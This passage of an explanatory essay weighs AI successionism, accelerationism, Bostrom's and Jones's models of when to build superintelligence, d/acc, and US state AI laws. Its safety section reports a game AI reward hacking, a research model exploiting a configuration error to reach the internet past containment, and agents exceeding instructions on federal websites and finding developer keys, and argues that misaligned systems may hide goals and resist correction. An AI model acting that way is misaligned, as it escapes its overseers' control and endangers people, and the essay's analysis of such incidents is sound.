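Sutton relies less on comparing lives. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no single authority governs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. The last reason is debatable, since physicists seldom rule over politicians, though humans do have power over chimpanzees. As with premise 4, even if succession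 is inevitable, it doesn't follow that it should happen.

Sutton welcomes the prospect of AI succeeding humanity because he thinks it would begin a new stage in the history of the universe. Humans, animals and plants replicate without understanding how their offspring work. He expects people to understand the minds they design, and those minds to design others, perhaps without replicating at all. So he sees succession as the end of the age of replicators, not as the strongest replicator winning. AI hasn't developed this way so far, since developers copy models they only partly understand.

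He added that humanity's record is poor and that people shouldn't feel entitled to control the future. Faggella used the title "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place" for another interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton told Patel, for example, that most people have no say over who controls nuclear weapons. That is true of individuals, but less true of the public as a whole as long as governments depend on its work.

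Patel said that Russians in the early 1900s had good reason to want change, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering. He also doubted that kinship is enough to make a successor acceptable, since Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to Nazi descendants. Sutton had said that we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring. If so, we can't infer how they will behave from the fact that we call them offspring.

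### Loyalty and consent

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the idea that people must justify favouring humans from the universe's point of view. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans can matter to each other without mattering to it. He also thought speciesism was unlike racism, because racists usually invent further reasons for how they treat people, such as that those people are stupid or dangerous, while people openly and sensibly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone.

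Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with them would be "Which side are you on?"

A successionist can answer that people have asked this question in many unjust wars and have used loyalty to excuse terrible things. Loyalty does need limits. Parents may feed their own children before a neighbour's, but they may not take the neighbour's food. Similarly, humans may refuse to die out for the sake of better minds, but this gives them no right to torture those minds. Even this limited loyalty is enough to reject the claim that humans should let AI replace them.

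Consent is a more practical problem. Sutton told a reporter that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that people like Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future". Kulveit points out that most humans want their children to inherit the world, so he expects replacement to come mainly through force or trickery. He thinks people alive now have no right to decide this for everyone who might live later.

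Replacing humanity with AI would threaten to end the lives or family lines of people who object to it. That makes it different from the printing press, which people built without asking everyone's permission.

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and Shiller respects people's right to have children. This makes their position much more humane, but it also makes extinction unlikely. Suppose 99 per cent of people decided to have no children. If the remaining 80 million or so grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 8 billion people again in less than 500 years. For humanity to die out, almost everyone would have to choose not to have children, and the descendants of those who did have them would have to make the same choice. If successionists accept that a large human population may continue, they are really arguing about how humans and machines should share resources.

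Guillaume Verdon hopes people will avoid the choice by merging with machines or living in symbiosis with them. Alexander is sceptical about merging. He writes that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but that the human now adds nothing. He expects the same to happen to a partnership between a brain and an AI, with merged people lagging behind the AI only slightly less than everyone else.

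### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but most of his essay explains why it might spread whether or not it is true. Many AI developers have heard the argument that AI could kill everyone, and they are building it anyway. Like most people, they want to see themselves as good. Others feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction or want to be on the winning side. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir lets people see the builders as heroes and the outcome as a happy one. People tend to keep and repeat ideas that relieve discomfort, so he expects some form of successionism to catch on even if nobody sets out to invent it.

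The view that AI should replace humanity can draw on existing ideas, including contempt for humans as violent apes, the fight against prejudice, the image of AI as our children and the belief that progress can't be stopped. Kulveit also includes the physics in the *Notes*, as an example of impressive reasoning that most readers can't check. AI could add to the view's appeal. Chatbots that claim to be conscious and bond with their users may win sympathy, time and money, which helps the idea of AI rights to spread.

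None of this refutes successionism, since people can believe something true for bad reasons. A similar explanation could apply to its opponents, because people who warn of an AI catastrophe can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit puts his direct arguments against successionism in an appendix.

His theory predicts that successionism will be most common among people who work closest to advanced AI and will grow as the technology improves. The researchers at Faggella's symposium fit this pattern, but guests at an invitation-only event are not a fair sample. A survey comparing AI developers with similar engineers in other industries would be a better test.

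Ideas are replicators too, and some spread because they comfort the people who repeat them, so this idea's growing popularity is not evidence that it is right.

### Winning or deserving to win

Several people would accept a successor to humanity only under certain conditions. Shiller wants minds with much better lives than ours. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and would hand the flame to a machine that could carry it further. The title of his podcast interview with the British cosmologist Martin Rees gives Rees's condition: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Alexander would want the successors to be conscious individuals who cared about art and philosophy and didn't take over by force. He thinks aliens who came to kill us would be less superior to us than they believed.

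Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, questions whether a posthuman condition would be an improvement, but agrees that being better is the only morally compelling reason to want it. The strong version of e/acc instead holds that a successor is justified in replacing humanity if it wins the competition.

If a reliable test for consciousness showed that the AI about to overtake humanity felt nothing, Shiller, Faggella and Rees would all have reason to try to stop it. Someone who holds the strong version would not, and neither would Land, who trusts intelligence above everything else.

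Kulveit notes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat that claim as support for whatever form is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. The modest claim is plausible, but it gives people no reason to hurry. They would need time to find out what a successor would be like, and the power to refuse one that felt nothing or meant them harm.

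## Whether faster AI development makes catastrophe more or less likely

Supporters of the moderate version of e/acc want faster AI development because they expect AI to give people longer and better lives. They should therefore want to slow down if moving fast would probably kill those people instead.

Many AI safety researchers, like accelerationists, expect enormous benefits from AI. The two groups disagree mainly about how much an extra year of preparation would reduce the danger, and whether anyone could gain that year without causing something worse.

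### Why safety researchers want more time

The safety researchers' main worry is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers and users did not intend. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers train AI by rewarding what they can measure, which is never exactly what they want.
2. As AI takes on longer and harder tasks, people find it harder to check the results.
3. A capable system with the wrong goal has reasons to hide it and to resist correction.
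4. Some of the resulting failures would be impossible to undo.
5. So extra time is valuable if people use it to get better at setting and checking goals.

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets. Its boat caught fire and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Anyone watching could see what had gone wrong, but this kind of failure is much harder to spot when an AI writes a hundred thousand lines of code that pass every test.

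Suppose the longest task an AI can complete doubles in length every six months, while the longest task people can reliably check doubles every year. If the two are equal today, in three years AI will be able to complete tasks eight times as long as people can reliably check. If AI progress slowed to one doubling a year, the two would stay equal.

Accelerationists can reply that AI will speed up the checking too. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If checking improves as fast as everything else, faster development does not widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can check. But people then have to trust the AI that does the checking, which is the same problem the checking was meant to solve.

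None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone. Others put the risk at a few per cent. Step 3 is the most disputed, because a system can do the wrong thing without a lasting goal to protect.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Until recently, most of the evidence came from games and laboratory tests. In response to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped much of its own research that let models run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training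 run. One reason was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

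OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The public learned of the pause on about 25 September, just after OpenAI had disclosed a different set of incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reported that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another they reposted elsewhere information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already published. They do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

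These events support the first two steps of the safety argument. A leading developer found that its models did things it had not asked for and that its containment was weaker than it had thought. OpenAI now wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it admits that this documentation is hard to make as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

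The evidence for step 3 is weaker. An agent that reposts public data may just be overdoing its task, and nothing in these reports shows that the models had a hidden long-term aim.

The September incident also gives accelerationists some encouragement. Monitors caught the problem, and the company resumed work after 11 days. Its engineers learned about the flaw by running a real model, without a government ban, and years of theory might not have revealed it. But this kind of pause begins only when somebody notices a problem, so it would not help with a model that misbehaved in ways the monitors missed or only after its release.

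OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also said that its safety measures greatly delayed its research. A company that skipped these measures would move faster, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues describes this pressure to skip them.

### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen claims that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. If AI could prevent all those deaths, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.7 per cent of the people now alive, while extinction would kill all of them. So, counting only people alive today, a year's delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

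People who disagree only about the size of the risk can reach opposite conclusions about delaying AI for a year of safety work. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and the work removes a tenth of it. The risk falls by 2 percentage points, which saves 164 million lives on average, while the delay leads to 60 million deaths. If the risk is only 2 per cent, the same work cuts it by 0.2 points and saves about 16 million lives, but the delay still leads to 60 million deaths.

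The break-even figure also depends on what AI could do for people and on whose lives count:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies one year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.7 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| AI would give ten more years to each person who would have died, and extinction would cost the average person 40 | 0.2 points |
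| AI would prevent all deaths and end other extinction risks of 0.1 per cent a year | 0.8 points |
| As in the row above, but a billion years of future generations also count | 0.1 points |

In the last row, the deaths of people alive today hardly affect the answer because the future population is so much larger. Nick Bostrom made this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He began with a point that accelerationists like, that every year of delay in settling space wastes a vast number of possible lives. But if the future might last a billion years, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, so he concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed.

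The first row uses assumptions that favor accelerationists. Even a brilliant AI would need time to test drugs and get them to poor countries, and it could not prevent every accident and murder. But the slow rollout makes less difference than it seems, because if treatments take ten years to reach everyone, starting a year later still delays them by a year.

### Bostrom's case for going ahead

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked what would be best for people who are already alive. He rejected the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a healthy person can decline to play. He instead compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but would die of the disease without it.

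In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under this model, building superintelligence with a chance x of killing everyone is worthwhile if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable.

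That number depends more on the assumed 1,400 years than on anything about AI. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent. Most people would also refuse to trade 40 fairly certain years for a 4 per cent chance of 1,400. Bostrom recognises that many people place more value on the years they already expect than on distant extra ones, and some of his models allow for this. But with the curve he takes from health economics, the adjustment would lower the limit in the simple case only to about 93 per cent.

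People can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model lets safety work shrink the risk year by year, and gives the best delay as

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk from launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁, which he sets at 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay. The formula gives these delays:

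| Risk today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress usually favours an immediate launch, since people age while they wait and gain little safety. Fast progress favours a short delay because the work is soon done. High risk combined with steady but not quick safety progress favours the longest delays.

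One of Bostrom's simplifications makes the recommended wait in his model too short. He uses a death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year. But he also gives the actual number of deaths as 170,000 a day, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. The real rate is lower because much of the population is young and unlikely to die for decades. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, a society facing a 20 per cent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year should wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

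Bostrom does not treat his results as policy advice. In a note on LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and stressed that the paper leaves out the interests of future generations. Readers raised other omissions, such as people's desire for their children to have happy lives and, from one commenter, the simple wish for the world not to end. For such reasons, a dying man might well refuse a drug that had a 50% chance of curing him and a 50% chance of killing his whole family.

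Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests the paper considers, and at 58 he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or very poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Any single date would therefore be too late for some people and too risky for others. Bostrom adds that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more.

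He suggests developing AI quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. His more detailed models support neither a general slowdown now nor rushing all the way to release.

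This is sensible if the people in charge will stop. They would have to recognise the right moment and stop then, when the prize was closest and rivals were only months behind, and the system would have to be safe enough to study. OpenAI's pauses are mildly encouraging, but it is easier to give up 11 days than a year. In the model in Binder's (2021) *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Whoever decides when to launch may therefore launch too soon for everyone else, even if they fully understand the danger.

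### Growth and the danger of standing still

Most people hope that AI will make them richer as well as healthier. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. It should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk, which happens when

g/δ = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

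Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and u(c) is how well off people are when they consume c. The right-hand side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. If every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would then face a 33 per cent chance of extinction, and would be 55 times richer if they survived. If each doubling is instead worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a total extinction risk of 4.4 per cent.

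The second case seems closer to how most people in rich countries feel. They would not put their children at much risk for a third car, so money alone is a poor reason to risk extinction. But Bostrom notes in his summary of the paper that the tolerable risk rises a great deal if AI also reduces mortality, because people are then weighing lives saved against lives that could be lost.

In Jones's model, AI is dangerous and the world without it is safe. Jezos and bayeslord deny that stagnation is safe, and an economic model supports them. In "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive,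 so they pay for more safety. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period and improve the odds of surviving it, even if it adds some risk at first.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years and carries an extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year, perhaps from nuclear war. The total risk is 18 per cent. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts only 50 years, the total falls to 9.5 per cent.

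Now suppose the danger comes from new discoveries. Humanity has to make 100 of them, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing extinction. The total risk is again 18 per cent, but making the discoveries in half the time does not reduce it. If haste doubles the risk of each discovery because nobody has time to prepare, the total rises to 33 per cent.

Whether faster AI development makes catastrophe more likely depends largely on which kind of danger is larger. Nuclear war and natural pandemics threaten people every year that they remain unprotected, and AI might help with both. The danger from misalignment comes mostly with each step to a more capable system, and its size depends on how well people have prepared. The main question about AI is whether to take a few more years over some of these steps. The argument against stagnation has little force there, although centuries of stagnation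 would probably be disastrous.

### How slowing down can backfire

A pause planned for a year of safety work can also go wrong, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it might. If careful companies stop, careless ones may take the lead. If governments exempt national security, research may move from civilian companies into secret military programmes. Chips may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in one dangerous leap when the pause ends. And a pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when pausing would do more good.

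His list also includes Verdon's main fear, that the machinery needed to enforce a pause would push the world towards totalitarianism. This is a good reason to worry about a permanent worldwide ban, but it applies much less to a company delaying its own release, because such a delay needs no inspectors and ends, at the latest, when a rival catches up.

Speed also concentrates power. If the leading developer races ahead, especially if its AI helps build better AI, the capability gap that Verdon fears may grow until nobody can close it. The gap shrinks when the leader pauses. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, take a middle position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

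### Whether anyone can choose

These calculations matter only if people can change the pace of AI development. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close to arguing that they can't. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can dam for a while but can't keep from reaching the bottom.

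Their best evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also point out that, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, the Aztecs had street grids, irrigation, taxes and a hereditary nobility when the Spanish arrived.

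Barnett and colleagues respond to the obvious counterexample, nuclear power, by arguing that countries could restrict it because coal and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning is harder to explain this way. Barnett and colleagues say that a country would wait decades for any advantage from cloning, so one generation's restraint is weak evidence that the restraint will last. They expect AI to bring large advantages quickly, so they expect every attempt to forgo AI to fail.

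The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Bell had torn up his plans, people would still have had telephones. But neither Bell nor Gray wanted to hold the telephone back, and no treaty or law required them to, so their story can't show what happens when everyone who could build something has a reason to wait. The path of technology also looks less fixed than Barnett and colleagues suggest, since the Aztecs lacked iron tools and used wheels only on small figurines.

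The history of nuclear weapons can also be read as evidence that restraint works. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, South Africa has dismantled the six it built, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Restraint can fail badly, as when the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme. But short pauses have worked. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on safety rules. Research soon resumed, and genetic engineering went on to transform medicine.

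Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which is a larger concession than it looks. They say that companies had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 by about 2020 and that OpenAI trained it two years later, which they offer as a sign of how quickly invention follows opportunity. But two years is a long time in Bostrom's table, and a delay that long could remove much of the risk if safety work were going well.

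The essay drew several replies. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but objects that this can change, and that a better coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to build. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can steer by building the better alternative first, and hopes for an AI equivalent of renewable energy. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller is sympathetic to the essay and believes that technology largely determines what a society is like, but complains that the essay gives no real argument that full automation will turn out well, which is a milder form of the mistake in premise 4.

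### Speeding up defence first

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc aims to steer technological development without stopping it. The "d" stands for several things, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. Buterin thinks some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and that people should speed up the protective ones first. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped keep invaders out, which made it easier for the Swiss to stay free without a powerful central ruler. He wants technology to give everyone similar protection.

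Examples of what this might include, listed at a summit he presented in November 2024, were protection against pandemics, more secure software, tools that help the public judge what is true, decentralised AI and sturdier physical infrastructure, according to the description of his talk *The d/acc Vision*. Clean indoor air is a simple case. Better ventilation and filters would slow the spread of a pathogen whether it arose naturally, leaked from a laboratory or was released as a weapon, and nobody can use them to start an epidemic.

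Most of these projects are worth doing whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, and they threaten nobody's freedom. Clean air and vaccines also save lives now, which weakens the objection that caution leads to deaths. But many technologies can be used for both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who fixes them and the thief who exploits them. Decentralised AI is even harder to classify, because it protects people against a government or company that controls the only powerful model, but also makes powerful models available to anyone who wants to design a virus. Defences such as air filters would also do little against a misaligned system that was running the power grid.

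On 25 March 2026, a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm released a debate between Buterin and Verdon. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) describes e/acc as the view that going faster is the only path forward, and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. Buterin and Verdon disagreed mainly about whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. They also discussed open-source AI, open hardware, and whether slowing down is realistic or desirable.

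That month, Buterin said he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four, according to Coinlive. He is not against AGI, and while he considers a four-year delay worthwhile, he would not accept a delay of four hundred years.

Comparing the deaths during a delay with the reduction in extinction risk helps to make sense of both judgements. About 3 per cent of the people now alive would die during a four-year delay. If AI could otherwise have saved them all, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points to make up for their deaths. That is plausible if the risk is 20 per cent and people use the time well, but impossible if the risk is 2 per cent. A delay of four hundred years would outlast everyone alive today, so for them it would be no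 better than never building AGI.

Buterin also doubted whether humanity can choose the eight-year path, which puts him closer to Verdon than his general position suggests. But d/acc can still help if the pace is fixed, because it changes the order in which things happen. An attacker with a new AI model may need an afternoon to break into a hospital's computers, while the hospital may need months to install the fixes. Giving defenders the model first narrows that gap. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun releasing some models to selected partners before everyone else.

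## The laws and policies each side supports

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers get a new model first, and politicians argue about whether a government should make that kind of decision instead. They seldom appeal to thermodynamics. The accelerationist side relies mostly on premise 3, that competition finds better systems than central control does, and premise 6, that people should speed AI up. Someone could reject the claims about physics (premise 1), the goodness of winning (premise 4) and machine successors (premise 5) and still hold almost every accelerationist position in the table.

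| Policy | Main supporters | Main opponents | Accelerationist case rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and pre-release testing | Many safety researchers | Verdon, Andreessen, many start-ups | Premise 3 |
| Liability for developers | Safety and consumer groups | Many developers and investors | Premise 3 |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Verdon, Andreessen, many academics | Some safety researchers; security conservatives, if the models are Chinese | Premise 3 |
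| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | The Trump administration, Andreessen's firm | Many state officials, unions, consumer groups | Premise 6 |
| Faster building of data centres and power | Accelerationists, AI companies, the administration | Some residents and environmental groups | Premise 6 |
| Agreed pauses or limits on capability | Many safety researchers, some heads of AI companies | Verdon and most accelerationists | Premises 2 and 3 |

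### California's SB 1047

The Californian state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training and publish a version of it
- be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled
- test whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack
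- take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

If a developer broke these rules and people died or suffered serious losses, the state attorney general could have sued. The maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that means $10 million and then $30 million.

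Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Wiener argued that the big companies had already promised to run such tests, so he was only holding them to it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI thought the federal government should deal with such risks. Other critics objected that nobody yet knew what "reasonable care" meant for a frontier model, so developers would find out only when they lost in court. Supporters replied that courts already apply this standard to all kinds of new products.

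Some of the fiercest opposition was over open-weight models. A company can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, and Wiener amended the shutdown rule to allow for this. But the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over versions that other people modified cheaply. If someone spent $50,000 stripping out a model's safeguards and then used it to attack a hospital, a court might have asked whether the developer should have foreseen it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that such rules would discourage companies from releasing open models, which universities and small firms depend on. She was probably right that some companies would have stopped, but whether that would have been a loss depends on how dangerous their models were.

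Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, he thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, because it judged models by their size and cost and not by how people used them. A small model that helps run a power grid could be more dangerous than a large one that drafts emails, but the bill would have covered only the large one. This criticism is fair, but it conflicts with the complaint from start-ups, who wanted the rules to cover fewer companies, because a size threshold, though crude, exempts small companies.

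### Testing, licensing and liability

Under SB 1047, developers would have run and judged their own tests, and they would not have needed official approval to release a model. The bill therefore did not create a licensing system, in which an agency must approve a model before its release, as it does with a new drug.

Accelerationists oppose both, but their case is much stronger against licences. An agency that licenses models has to decide which are safe enough, and premise 3 gives reasons to doubt that it can. Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company that spends $1 billion on training will hardly notice, while a start-up with $4 million will probably give up. Unlike the first objection, this one doesn't depend on premise 3, since even a well-informed agency could impose costs that only big companies can afford.

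The case for required testing rests on the danger of irreversible mistakes and the pressure that competition puts on careful companies, and it needs none of the six premises. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* argues that few developers set out to build something dangerous, but competition penalises those that take precautions. A minimum standard that binds every competitor removes that penalty. People can accept this and still believe that markets work better than planners for nearly everything else.

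Liability should appeal more to accelerationists than it does. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes can decide for itself how to prevent that harm, using knowledge that no official has. Liability also puts a price on harms like the factory smoke Hayek discussed.

Liability works badly for the largest harms, however. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It will therefore turn down a $50 million precaution that would prevent the disaster, even though the precaution is well worth the money to everyone else. Governments can reduce this problem by making developers buy insurance, but no insurer could pay for human extinction. People who fear extinction therefore can't rely on liability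 alone, though it might be the preferred rule of those who expect only ordinary accidents.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, legislators in California and New York turned from liability to transparency. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed this partly to the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June, in a version that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

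| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

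SB 53 also kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers. It aims to prevent "catastrophic risk", and The New Republic reported that it sets the threshold at more than 50 people seriously hurt or $1 billion in damage. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) think the remaining differences between the two states' laws are small but meaningful.

Both laws mainly hold companies to their own plans. A company that promises to test for biological weapons and doesn't has broken the law, but one that writes a weak plan and follows it may not have. This makes the laws weak against a careless developer, but also hard to attack with premise 3, because officials only need to check whether a company followed its plan, not know how to build a safe model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated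 transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has now passed a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety plans.

### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The House of Representatives made the first serious attempt at it in May 2025, when it passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove it, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

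On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried instead to limit state AI laws by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the plan depended on court rulings, the threat of lost funding, or a later act of Congress.

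So far the courts have given the administration little help. In July 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, arguing that the ban violated free speech. The Justice Department took xAI's side (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore leaves the free speech question largely open, and xAI has appealed.

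Congress has meanwhile moved towards combining pre-emption with federal rules:

- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected. A safety group told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
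- In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and national standards that would replace a patchwork of state ones.
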